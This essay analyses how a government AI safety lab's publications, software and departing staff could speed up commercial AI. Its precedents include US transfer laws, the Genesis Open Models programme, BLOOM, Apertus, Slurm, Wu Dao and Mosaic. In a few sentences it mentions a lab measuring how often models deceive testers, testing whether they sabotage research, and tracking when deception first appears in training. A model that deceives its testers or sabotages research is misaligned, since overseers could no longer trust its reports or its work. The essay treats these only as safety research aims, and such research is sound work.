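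Logs are useful partly because papers tend to leave out failures. Late in training, the Swiss team switched to a less precise number format called FP8, which made training about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), the model's prediction errors rose sharply, and the team went back to the old format. Anyone planning the same switch can now learn about this problem without paying for the experiment.

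A safety lab could publish many of its findings without revealing its training methods. For example, it could report how often a model deceived its testers and describe the tests in general terms. Outside scientists could not rebuild the model to check the result, so the lab would probably face constant requests to release more.

### American rules that favour sharing

In the United States, federal law has pushed government laboratories towards sharing their results with companies since 1980.

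The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made technology transfer part of federal laboratories' job. Under the Act as Congress later amended it, every scientist and engineer at a federal laboratory shares this responsibility, so far as the laboratory's mission allows. Directors must count transfer work in a person's favour in promotions and performance reviews. A laboratory with 200 or more technical staff must have at least one full-time post for finding outside uses for its work.

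A 1986 amendment let government-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies, and Congress extended this to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but no money. The company can obtain an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make during the project. The partners can keep results confidential for up to five years. Companies release several generations of AI models in that time, so such an agreement could give one company a lab's methods and keep them from its competitors until they were out of date.

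The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small companies own and patent inventions they make with federal money, if they report them to the government and try to bring them into use. A 1983 presidential memorandum offered much the same terms to large companies. The Act probably matters less for AI than for medicines, because it applies to patentable inventions, and much of a training recipe consists of data, settings and judgement that nobody patents. When a lab does patent something, competitors can learn how it works by reading the patent.

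The expectation that unclassified basic research stays open comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1985. It keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and the government classifies them when national security requires control. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. A study of how a model represents the truth would clearly qualify, but a frontier training run might not, because the companies that do them mostly keep the details to themselves.

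The rules that would apply to a safety lab depend on who runs it. If civil servants run it, as at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Stevenson-Wydler Act applies, and the government owns most staff inventions. If a contractor runs it for the Department of Energy, as at nearly all of the department's national laboratories, both Stevenson-Wydler and the Bayh-Dole Act apply. Only Bayh-Dole would apply to a private non-profit with federal grants. None of these rules would apply to British or European labs.

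The rules don't require a lab to publish a training recipe. Agencies may sign cooperative agreements but don't have to, and in exceptional circumstances they can restrict a contractor's patent rights. Incentives create more pressure to share than the rules do. Staff get credit for helping industry, the transfer office needs results to justify itself, and partner companies expect something in return for their help.

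Congress could remove most of these incentives in the statute that founds the lab. It could exempt the lab from the transfer duties, base promotions on safety results, require a review before staff publish training methods, and forbid exclusive deals with companies. A president could rewrite the 1985 directive without Congress, but could not waive the two Acts. Writing about the order that launched the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI, the legal research institute LawAI notes that an executive order cannot itself provide new legal authority.

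That order, the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), is an example of the rules a new lab might have if nobody considered spillover. It requires the Secretary of Energy to prepare standard agreements for cooperative research and model sharing, and to set policies on licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. The Secretary must also report every year on partnerships with companies, including any "technology transitions or commercialization activities". If Congress copied these provisions for a safety lab, the lab would have to report each year on how much it had helped industry.

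### The Genesis Open Models programme

On 7 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will produce large models for scientific research and release their weights. The department invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute models, data and help with fine-tuning (further training for a particular field). The programme isn't a safety lab, and capability spillover isn't a concern for it because it exists partly to give industry better models. But it shows what a government asks for and promises to release when it sponsors the training of a large model.

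The first model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with Arcee AI, a San Francisco company. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model of around a trillion parameters, built on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data, pretrains and post-trains the model, and handles the release. Scientists at the national laboratories supply material, choose representative tasks, design evaluations and check the results. The department's material must pass the department's release review before the project can use it.

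Much of the training will take place in "workbenches", which reproduce messy, real research projects. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the example of a researcher who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory logs. Each workbench will contain the code, data, tools, partial results and failures needed to reconstruct the work. The model will have to plan the project, change its approach when the evidence changes, recover when tools fail, and write a report that another researcher can check.

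To build these workbenches, the programme publicly called for contributions. The Department of Energy asked for scientific text and code for pretraining. For post-training, it wanted worked examples, complete research environments, reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring rubrics and verifiers, which are programs that check whether an answer is right. Applications for the first post-training round closed on 25 August, and successful applicants had to deliver by 14 September. The department expected further rounds every three months. Contributors keep ownership of their material and set the terms for its use. In return for contributing, they get credit in the technical report and early access to the model to evaluate it.

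Tasks with automatic graders are among the most useful things a lab could give a company, and here a government is collecting them and passing them to one. The department reviews each application for scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, and technical integration before making a final selection. The listed criteria don't include whether the material would also make AI more capable in general. A safety lab that borrowed this procedure would need to add that criterion, because it would also need realistic research environments to test whether a model sabotages research.

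It is unclear how much Arcee's commercial models will gain. Each contributor's terms may limit what the company can do with a task after the project ends. But its engineers will learn which kinds of task improve a model and which ones a model can cheat on, and contracts can do little to restrict how they use that experience. Other companies will get the weights, a technical report and some public workbenches, but the department has not promised to release the full set of tasks and graders.

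Arcee planned to release the model before the end of 2026, but neither it nor its technical report seems to have appeared by early December. The programme is therefore evidence of what governments intend to share, but not yet of what companies do with it.

### BLOOM and Apertus

Two older projects got further, and both documented their methods in unusual detail. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

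| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 176 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | About 2 | About 214 |
| Chips | 384 | Up to 4,096 |
| Arithmetic operations, roughly | 4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Human languages | 46 | 1,811 |
| Released | Weights, intermediate copies, code, logs, the engineers' diary, part of the data | Weights, intermediate copies, code, logs, scripts to rebuild the data, post-training data, evaluations |

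The estimates of arithmetic operations use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. By this measure, training Apertus took about sixteen times as much computing as training BLOOM, but only a small fraction of what the largest training runs of its time used.

BLOOM's training method was out of date before the model was finished. Training began on 11 March 2022. Later that month, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla study, which showed that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. The researchers suggested about 20 tokens per parameter, ten times as many as BLOOM had. A company that copied BLOOM's ratio would have used its training budget inefficiently.

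Several companies found uses for BLOOM. Bloomberg based the architecture of its 2023 finance model, BloombergGPT, on BLOOM's and trained the model from scratch on its own data. SambaNova and Together, two American AI companies, adapted BLOOM's weights into a chatbot called BLOOMChat. Du Xiaoman, a Chinese financial company, also built a chatbot on BLOOM. None of these companies was a leading developer of general-purpose AI, and only Bloomberg is known to have used BLOOM's design to make a new model.

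Apertus is more useful as a source of methods. The Swiss team started from a standard design similar to Meta's Llama models and tested changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two most helpful changes were the new activation function and an optimiser called AdEMAMix, which uses information from further back in training than the usual optimisers. The team then combined all the successful changes in a model with 3 billion parameters, which matched the prediction error of a well-tuned standard model after training on 30–40% less text.

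The team also compared its recipe with that of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, using the same text in the same order. Early in training, the Swiss recipe needed 46% fewer tokens to reach the same error with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 30% fewer with a 7-billion-parameter model. Such savings would be useful to a company with a similar starting point. But they may be smaller in larger models, and the team did not train a standard 70-billion-parameter model for comparison.

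AdEMAMix also shows how hard it can be to assign credit for a method. A researcher at EPFL had proposed it in 2024 with two colleagues at Apple, so a company already knew about it. Apertus added evidence that the optimiser stays stable in a long run with 70 billion parameters, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe as a first at that scale. A public lab may often contribute to commercial AI by paying for large, expensive tests of ideas that companies know about but have not tried.

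In the best-documented commercial use of Apertus, the telecoms company Swisscom offers the finished model to its business customers. It is harder to tell whether any company has used Apertus's training methods, because companies rarely say which papers they learned from.

Some projects now disclose their work as they do it. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a training run on 18 trillion tokens, using chips donated by a private foundation. Anyone can follow the code, experiments and logs live. At the start, the team published a prediction of how well the model would score once pretraining finished in December. If such predictions prove accurate, other developers will have a tested way to forecast the results of an expensive run from cheap ones. Marin is not a government project, but a government lab committed to complete openness would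 do much the same.

BLOOM and Apertus are imperfect precedents for a safety lab because their teams wanted others to copy their work, whereas a safety lab could choose to publish less. On the other hand, both models were well behind the frontier, so their teams had fewer secrets to give away than a lab that kept up with the leading companies.

### Companies ahead of the lab and companies behind it

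One objection is that frontier companies would learn very little from a public lab's papers, because they have more chips, more engineers and more experience of large runs. Apertus used training code from Nvidia, a tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) from the French company Mistral, and an architecture close to Meta's. In the Genesis Mission, too, knowledge and equipment flow largely from companies to the state. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes scientific agents built on the best reasoning models from American industry. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI will also provide models to the national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the partners. Wilkinson's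 *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that companies are contributing tools and computing worth $2.4 billion.

Economists have also found that publications alone have little effect on corporate research. So for a lab at the level of Apertus, the objection is probably right about the leading companies. It is weaker for a lab that trains frontier models, because the leading companies don't all know the same methods. A lab that had caught up with them would know some that one company had found and another had not. Leading companies can also benefit from even an occasional good idea, because they can test a published method very cheaply on a small model and, if it works, they have the chips to use it at full scale.

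Smaller and later developers have more to gain from published methods. Arcee is a good example, even apart from its government work. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company at first adapted other developers' models, and had $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own. Its 2025 models, including one with 400 billion parameters, cost about $20 million in total, and investors now value the company at more than $1 billion. A developer with so little money can't afford many failed experiments, so a reliable recipe helps it a great deal. Arcee based part of Trinity's architecture on designs that DeepSeek had published.

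Larger companies also learn from published training methods. In early 2024, DeepSeek described GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses fewer computing resources, and in 2025 Alibaba used it to train the reasoning abilities of its Qwen3 models. The transfer did not depend on DeepSeek being a company, so companies would presumably have picked up an equally good method from a public lab just as quickly.

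Later developers can already learn from many published training methods. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that the company was trying to catch up with Chinese open models, whose developers often publish detailed reports along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, shares its models' data, code, evaluations and documentation, with support from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. A government lab's paper would help these developers only if it contained something that the open literature lacks. The lab would therefore have to be ahead of the best open developers, though it could still be behind the leading closed ones.

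Helping later developers speeds up progress at the frontier only if stronger competition makes the leaders hurry or attracts more investment. It could even slow that progress if cheap open models reduce the profits that pay for the next large training run.

A paper is most likely to bring forward more capable AI if it comes from a lab at or near the frontier and describes a general training method that no open developer has published. A lab could identify many of these papers before publication by comparing its drafts with the latest open reports. It could then publish the safety findings and hold back the method until someone else described it. If open developers would have found the method within six months, waiting six months would remove most of the speed-up that the paper itself would have caused.

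## Software and know-how for running large training clusters

Besides a training recipe, a developer needs the software and experience to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks without repeated crashes. Government laboratories were running huge scientific simulations long before anyone trained a language model, and AI companies now use some of the tools those laboratories wrote.

### Why large runs keep stopping

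In a large run, groups of chips work on different batches of text. Each group calculates a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on its batch. Before the next step, all N groups average their gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every group needs the same average, so fast chips wait for the slowest one, and a single failed chip or network card can stop the run. The more chips a job uses, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each chip had one chance in a thousand of failing when a job starts, a job on 64 chips would start 94% of the time, but one on 4,096 chips would start less than 2% of the time.

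*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems in training Apertus, the Swiss public model. A fault in an NVIDIA compiler made jobs that used enough chips almost certain to crash at start-up, and the team could not easily reproduce it in tests. Network congestion also delayed small control messages, which slowed every chip that was waiting for them.

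Storage was the other main bottleneck. The chips read 63 terabytes of training text from disks shared with other scientists, so training speed varied with how heavily those scientists used the disks, until the team moved the text to faster drives. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that in a Korean run on 504 chips, a storage bottleneck appeared only at around 60 servers. Tests on two to four servers could not have predicted it.

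Because crashes are inevitable, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state from which they can restart. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. The Swiss team used a standard formula to choose the interval:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving costs one minute and something fails every five hours, the best interval is about 24 minutes.

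Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed failure figures for a recent run. The company pretrained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 NVIDIA chips for 21.9 days. The run stopped and recovered 103 times, or about five times a day. Power faults sometimes shut down every machine at once. Failed network cards left the job hanging without an error message, and security credentials expired in the middle of the run. Training typically took ten minutes to resume and roughly an hour to return to nearly full speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching that speed.

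For most of the run, Reflection spent about 73% of the time on training steps that counted towards the final model. The company then relaunched with all the fixes it had collected, and the figure rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. That is about a quarter more training per day from the same chips, which gives some idea of how much this know-how helps. But Reflection worked out the fixes within about three weeks, so a public lab that published them would have saved the company little time.

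Larger companies had learned to cope with failures earlier. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 used 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them, yet Meta kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time.

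Numerical errors can be harder to find than crashes. Wan and colleagues describe chips that returned wrong results without reporting a fault. When one chip produces a corrupted gradient, averaging spreads the error to every copy of the model and hides where it began. In one case, the engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Software bugs can also make training unstable. The Swiss team had to fix one in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open training software, that made gradients grow late in training.

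### Slurm, from Livermore to NVIDIA

A job scheduler decides which work runs on a shared cluster, when, and on which machines. Users state how many chips they need and for how long, and the scheduler holds each job in a queue until enough chips are free. For AI training, a good scheduler also puts each job on chips with fast connections between them and replaces machines that break, pausing less important work if no spare machines are free.

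Poor scheduling wastes a lot of expensive hardware. At the Allen Institute for AI, researchers ask for two to three times as many chips as the institute has. The institute's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* reports that under its old scheduler, some researchers ran empty jobs to hold chips for later, and eventually every job had high priority.

Slurm, the most widely used scheduler on large scientific machines, came from a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2001, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was considering replacing proprietary supercomputers with ordinary hardware and open-source software, according to SchedMD. It found no suitable open-source program for managing such a cluster, so it wrote Slurm and released a simple version in 2002. The Energy Department's software record (Ali, Albert and colleagues, 2008) lists Slurm under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone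 use, change and share the code.

In 2010, Slurm's lead developers, Morris Jette and Danny Auble, founded SchedMD to sell support for the free program, so companies and laboratories could get help when it broke. About ten years after Livermore began work on it, Slurm ran on around 30% of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to R&D World. SchedMD now puts the share at over 65%.

AI developers adopted Slurm too. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training. The Swiss team also used Slurm to train Apertus.

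When NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it had bought SchedMD, it promised to keep Slurm open-source and equally available for other companies' chips. Some engineers told Reuters they feared NVIDIA would write updates for its own chips first. NVIDIA cannot take back the code it has already released, and The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* quotes one expert who thinks many large users are ready to start their own version. But the government now depends on NVIDIA for expert help with software that its own laboratory wrote. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) released a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Energy and Defense Departments how much they now depended on NVIDIA. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had planned to buy Slurm support for a new supercomputer directly from SchedMD.

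AI companies clearly adopted Slurm, but it probably did little to make more capable AI arrive sooner. OpenAI uses a different method based on Google technology, presumably Kubernetes, an open system for running software across many machines. Reflection built its own scheduler on Kubernetes. Without Slurm, other developers could have done the same, bought a commercial scheduler, or written one from scratch. Each would have spent extra engineering time, perhaps months, but OpenAI's success suggests that this would not have delayed them long. In October, NVIDIA gave developers another option by open-sourcing Run:ai, another scheduler it had bought (NVIDIA, 2026).

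Livermore wrote Slurm for scientific computing and gave it away years before companies were training large language models. A safety lab's tools would already fit AI training, so companies could adopt them much sooner. Slurm's history is therefore better evidence that public infrastructure software spreads than of how quickly it would spread now.

### Message passing and the supercomputer contracts

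Programs on separate machines need a common way to exchange data. In the early 1990s, researchers from laboratories, universities and companies agreed on a standard called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Argonne National Laboratory helped write MPICH, a free version of it. MPI includes an operation called all-reduce, which can add up the gradients from every chip and send the total back to all of them.

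Some developers have used MPI directly for AI. *Distributed training on OpenShift AI 3.4 with Kubeflow Trainer v2* (Bitan, 2026) lists it among the established ways to run distributed training on Kubernetes. But Apertus and Beam both used NCCL, an NVIDIA library, for communication between chips. NCCL's main operations have the same names as MPI's, so its designers probably drew on the laboratories' work. It is unclear how much time this saved them, because any company linking thousands of chips would have needed something similar.

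The Energy Department also paid companies to develop parts for its future supercomputers. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* describes five rounds of contracts, worth about $455 million in government money:

| Programme | Year | Government money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | $62.5 million | Processors, memory and storage |
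| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | $25.4 million | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | Memory and complete servers |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | Turning designs into products |

Companies had to pay at least 40% of the research costs and in return kept the intellectual property. The department wanted them to sell the results to other customers, so this was technology transfer rather than spillover.

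The best-documented effect on AI hardware is at AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor in AI chips. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) traces AMD's MI300A chip to this research, which produced a design combining ordinary processors, graphics processors and memory in one package. AMD used the same modular components for the MI300X, which it aimed at language models. AMD said at its *Adapting AI Event* that Microsoft and Meta had deployed MI300 chips for their most important AI applications. According to the paper, demand for AI products also shaped the design, so AMD might have built a similar chip without the contracts, perhaps later.

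Another documented result is Slingshot, a supercomputer network that the contracts helped to develop. Alps uses it, so American public money helped to pay for developing the network used to train Apertus. Companies can buy Slingshot, but Reflection used other networks for Beam.

The contracts' effect on NVIDIA is plausible but much less certain. NVIDIA received $12.4 million for processor research under FastForward 1, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward*, and $8.5 million for network research in 2013, according to CDRinfo's *U.S. Government Awards NVIDIA $8.5M for Exascale Research* (2013). NVIDIA's *What Is NVLink?* describes NVLink, the company's fast link between chips, as a key part of two of the department's supercomputers. NVLink now connects the chips within each rack of Reflection's cluster. But none of this shows that the contracts led to NVLink, which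 NVIDIA had commercial reasons to develop.

CUDA, the software that lets programmers use NVIDIA's chips for general computing, has a clearer link to earlier public research. Dally (2025), in *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, traces it to an Energy Department-funded project in 2001 that produced Brook, a programming language for graphics chips. Brook's developer later joined NVIDIA and helped create CUDA. Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist and was arguing for public research funding, but the connection is credible because the same person worked on both.

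The PathForward contracts brought some work forward. An NVIDIA director told the Exascale Computing Project that PathForward had given the company "a mandate to do work now" on technologies it was considering for the future. Neither he nor the department estimated how much earlier the products came out. A safety lab might have the same effect if it paid chip makers to develop special hardware on the same terms, even if it wanted the hardware only for security. It would not if it bought standard machines.

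### Which way the knowledge flows now

In the Genesis Mission, the government is mostly a customer. NVIDIA is helping Argonne build two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, with the same "hardware, software and building blocks" that the major AI developers use, one of its vice presidents said at an event covered in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at the same event that the government would not design or build "the new biggest machines". Oak Ridge National Laboratory is leasing its new Lux supercomputer from AMD instead of buying it.

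The training software also comes from industry. Argonne's scientists will train models with NVIDIA's Megatron-Core, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. Reflection built its own training software from the closely related Megatron-LM, which the Swiss team also used. A safety lab that used this software would start with tools its competitors already had.

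Public teams also work under constraints that companies seldom face. The team training the successor to Apertus had to share the Alps supercomputer with unrelated projects, and for part of the time could train only at night and on weekends, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its engineers learned to stop and restart training at short notice, a skill of limited use to a company with its own cluster.

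Some knowledge still reaches companies through suppliers. The Swiss engineers worked with industry partners to find the cause of the delayed control messages, and the fix is now in libfabric, an open networking library, where it helps anyone with the same kind of network. NVIDIA has also fixed driver faults that the team ran into. Suppliers normally share fixes made for a public lab with their other customers, whatever the lab publishes. But companies running larger clusters with the same parts are likely to find most of these faults first.

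### What a safety lab might create first

A safety lab is most likely to lead where it needs something that companies have had little reason to build, such as a way to train models on a secure, isolated cluster. American weapons laboratories keep their classified nuclear systems on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers, but running a finished model is much simpler than training a new one.

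Reflection used outside services to alert engineers and track performance. For reinforcement learning, it ran practice environments on more than 20 clusters across two cloud providers. An air-gapped lab would need its own versions of all this, along with spare parts on site and a safe way to bring in suppliers' software fixes.

Companies would want to know how to secure a training cluster mainly to protect their models from theft. Adding security would probably make training slower and more expensive, so this knowledge would do little to advance capabilities directly. It could still speed up a company that had to meet strict security rules before starting a large run, because the company could use a tested design instead of developing its own. The safety benefit would probably be larger than this speedup, since better security also makes it harder for thieves to spread dangerous models.

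Tools for recording what happens inside a model during training would be more useful for capabilities. A safety lab might save internal activity throughout a run to see when deception first appears, and engineers could use the same records to find out why a run became unstable. Companies are already working on such tools. Reflection cut the time to collect measurements across its chips from about 15 seconds to one second per measured step, and its checkpoint software could also export internal activity. A lab's tools would have to record much more than that to give companies a real advantage.

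## Engineers and researchers moving to companies

When an engineer leaves a public lab for a company, the company gains knowledge that isn't in the lab's papers or software. A lab has less control over knowledge that leaves this way than over what it publishes, and companies will usually offer its staff much more money.

### What papers leave out

One training run can produce a lot of this knowledge. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu trained a language model with 130 billion parameters. More than 30 trial runs at roughly that size failed first. The team spent months studying sudden jumps in the model's prediction errors, which can ruin a run. They eventually noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a jump in the gradients, and that the trouble usually began in the embedding layer, which turns each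 fragment of text into a list of numbers.

The fix takes one line of code:

e′ = αe + (1 − α) × fixed(e)

Here e is the list of numbers for a fragment, and "fixed" marks the copy that the training software treats as a constant. The two parts add up to e, so the model's answers stay the same. But only the first part passes a gradient back, so with α set to 0.1 the embedding layer receives a tenth of the usual gradient.

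Anyone can copy that line, but the engineers also remember what the failed runs looked like, which explanations they abandoned, and how long they waited before stopping a failing run. Even the final run went off course three times, and the team had only 60 days on its 768 chips to fix the problems. People mostly learn to handle such problems by working alongside someone who has faced them before.

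Zeng and colleagues published their logs and many of their failures, which companies seldom do. A company that wants to know what a competitor tried and abandoned can often find out lawfully only by hiring one of its employees, and the law still limits what that person may reveal.

This knowledge goes out of date, though. Much of the team's trouble came from a number format with a narrow range, which most developers have since stopped using for large runs, so the fix is of little use today. Other teams also solved the problem without hiring anyone from Tsinghua. Meta's OPT and the public model BLOOM became unstable in the same way at about the same time. Meta's engineers skipped some data and adjusted settings by hand, while BLOOM's engineers changed the embedding layer and accepted a somewhat weaker model.

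### The Beijing academy and Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is the closest precedent for a public AI lab whose researchers went on to lead companies. The city of Beijing and China's science ministry set it up as a non-profit in November 2018. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reports that the academy brought together scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with leaders from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Its aims included developing general AI and turning research into products, and it was not a safety lab.

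In 2021 the academy released two generations of models called Wu Dao. News reports described the second as a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The documented models used much less computing than GPT-3. By Ding and Xiao's figures, CPM, the first language model in the family, used about a five-hundredth as much, and the image generator CogView used about a twelfth. Wu Dao was a large project for China at the time, but it was not at the frontier.

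Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the academy's vice director of academics, led more than 100 researchers from several institutions, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. By 2024 a number of them were running prominent start-ups, as Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, reported. Public records connect at least three people to both Wu Dao and a start-up:

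| Person | Part in Wu Dao | Company | Where else they gained experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Led the project | Co-founded Zhipu, now Z.AI, in 2019 | Tsinghua |
| Liu Zhiyuan | Co-wrote the paper on CPM | Co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest, formed in 2022 | Tsinghua |
| Yang Zhilin | Took part, and co-wrote the paper on the language model GLM | Founded Moonshot AI in 2023 | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon, Google, Meta and an earlier start-up |

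These companies are commercially important. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for a model with public weights, and investors have valued the company at $50 billion, according to Caixin's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). Z.AI became the first Chinese start-up of its kind to go public, in January 2026, To Vima reports. ModelBest is also preparing to go public, according to Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026).

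None of the three simply left the academy for a company. Tang had co-founded Zhipu before Wu Dao began. Yang was already running a start-up, Recurrent AI, and gave an address there as his contact on *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), a paper from Tsinghua, the academy and MIT. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Completes New Financing Round of Hundreds of Millions of Yuan* reports that Liu is still an associate professor at Tsinghua. Because people worked for a university, a state-backed project and a company at once, knowledge could reach the company without anyone resigning.

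The academy's own survey of the field, *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), gives some idea of how mixed this community was. Ding and Xiao report that it contained plagiarised passages, but its author list is still informative. Only about one in ten of the hundred or so authors gave the academy as their employer. Most worked at universities, and some at Tencent, Huawei, JD, ByteDance or Microsoft.

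### How much the academy added

Tsinghua University's article makes it easy to give the academy too much credit, because it reads as though Tang's team created Zhipu to develop uses for Wu Dao. The company's three founders met in a Tsinghua lab and started it in June 2019, according to Caixin's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). Zhipu committed itself to large models because of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and took part in Wu Dao after that.

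Yang could have learned to train large models without Wu Dao. He had studied and worked in the United States, and in 2021 Recurrent AI also helped Huawei build its Pangu language model. All four of Moonshot's founders went to Tsinghua. Moonshot's engineers say their 2025 model, K2, relied heavily on DeepSeek's work, according to The Wire China. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

China would have had start-ups training large models even if the academy had never existed. Alibaba and Huawei each released a large model of their own in April 2021, and Baidu followed in July. When ChatGPT set off a rush of new companies in early 2023, some founders came straight from business. TechNode's *Who's who* (2023) lists one of them, Wang Huiwen, who co-founded the delivery company Meituan.

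Still, the academy gave researchers resources that a university lab could not easily afford. It provided computing for the second version of CPM and released a collection of cleaned Chinese text that later went into GLM-130B. The one-line fix for GLM-130B also came from Wu Dao, where researchers had first used it on CogView. Ming Ding and Tang Jie worked on both models. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* (2022) records that Zhipu was paying for the computing by then. A method from a state-backed project was therefore helping a company-funded run within about a year.

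OpenBMB, a group that makes free software for training and running large models, also seems to have moved towards the company along with Liu, who managed the team. The documentation for one of its tools describes the group as founded and supported by the academy and Tsinghua, but its GitHub page now lists the founders as ModelBest and Tsinghua's language researchers.

The academy probably brought these companies forward by months, mainly by paying for practice on large models before investors would. This is a judgement, since nobody knows how quickly Tang, Yang and Liu would have found computing power elsewhere. Huang Tiejun, who has led the academy, called incubating companies a "by-product" of its work in an interview that Peking University (2025) summarised. He also wanted it to be the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing, which implies that people would move on.

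A government safety lab could forbid its staff to hold company posts, which would close what was the most important route to industry in Beijing. But a lab at the frontier would have more knowledge to pass on than Wu Dao did. Skills are also less scarce than in 2021, when few people in China had trained a model with billions of parameters. Many companies now employ people who have.

### The Mosaic team leaves Illinois

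In Beijing, people moved gradually between overlapping jobs. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois, most of a team left at the same time.

In 1993 the centre released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular with ordinary users. Marc Andreessen, a student who worked there part-time, had written the first version with Eric Bina, a staff programmer. Andreessen graduated at the end of the year and moved to California. In April 1994 he started a company with Jim Clark, founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics. They flew to Illinois and hired Bina and four more of the centre's programmers.

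The team wrote a new browser from scratch and released a test version in October, six months after the company began. The university objected to the company's use of the Mosaic name and suspected it of using the centre's code. The company changed its name to Netscape and settled the dispute that December. By then its browser was on the way to replacing Mosaic. The university had rights over a name and some code, but the programmers were free to use what they had learned about which features people wanted and what made a browser slow.

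The code reached industry separately. The university licensed it through a local company, Spyglass, and Microsoft used it as the basis for the first Internet Explorer, which came out in August 1995, ten months after Netscape's test version. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft started later and had other priorities, but the people were clearly at least as useful to industry as the code.

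It is harder to estimate how much sooner the world got a good commercial browser, but the gain was probably less than a year, because several companies were already selling versions of Mosaic or writing rivals. Clark's money also accounts for part of that gain.

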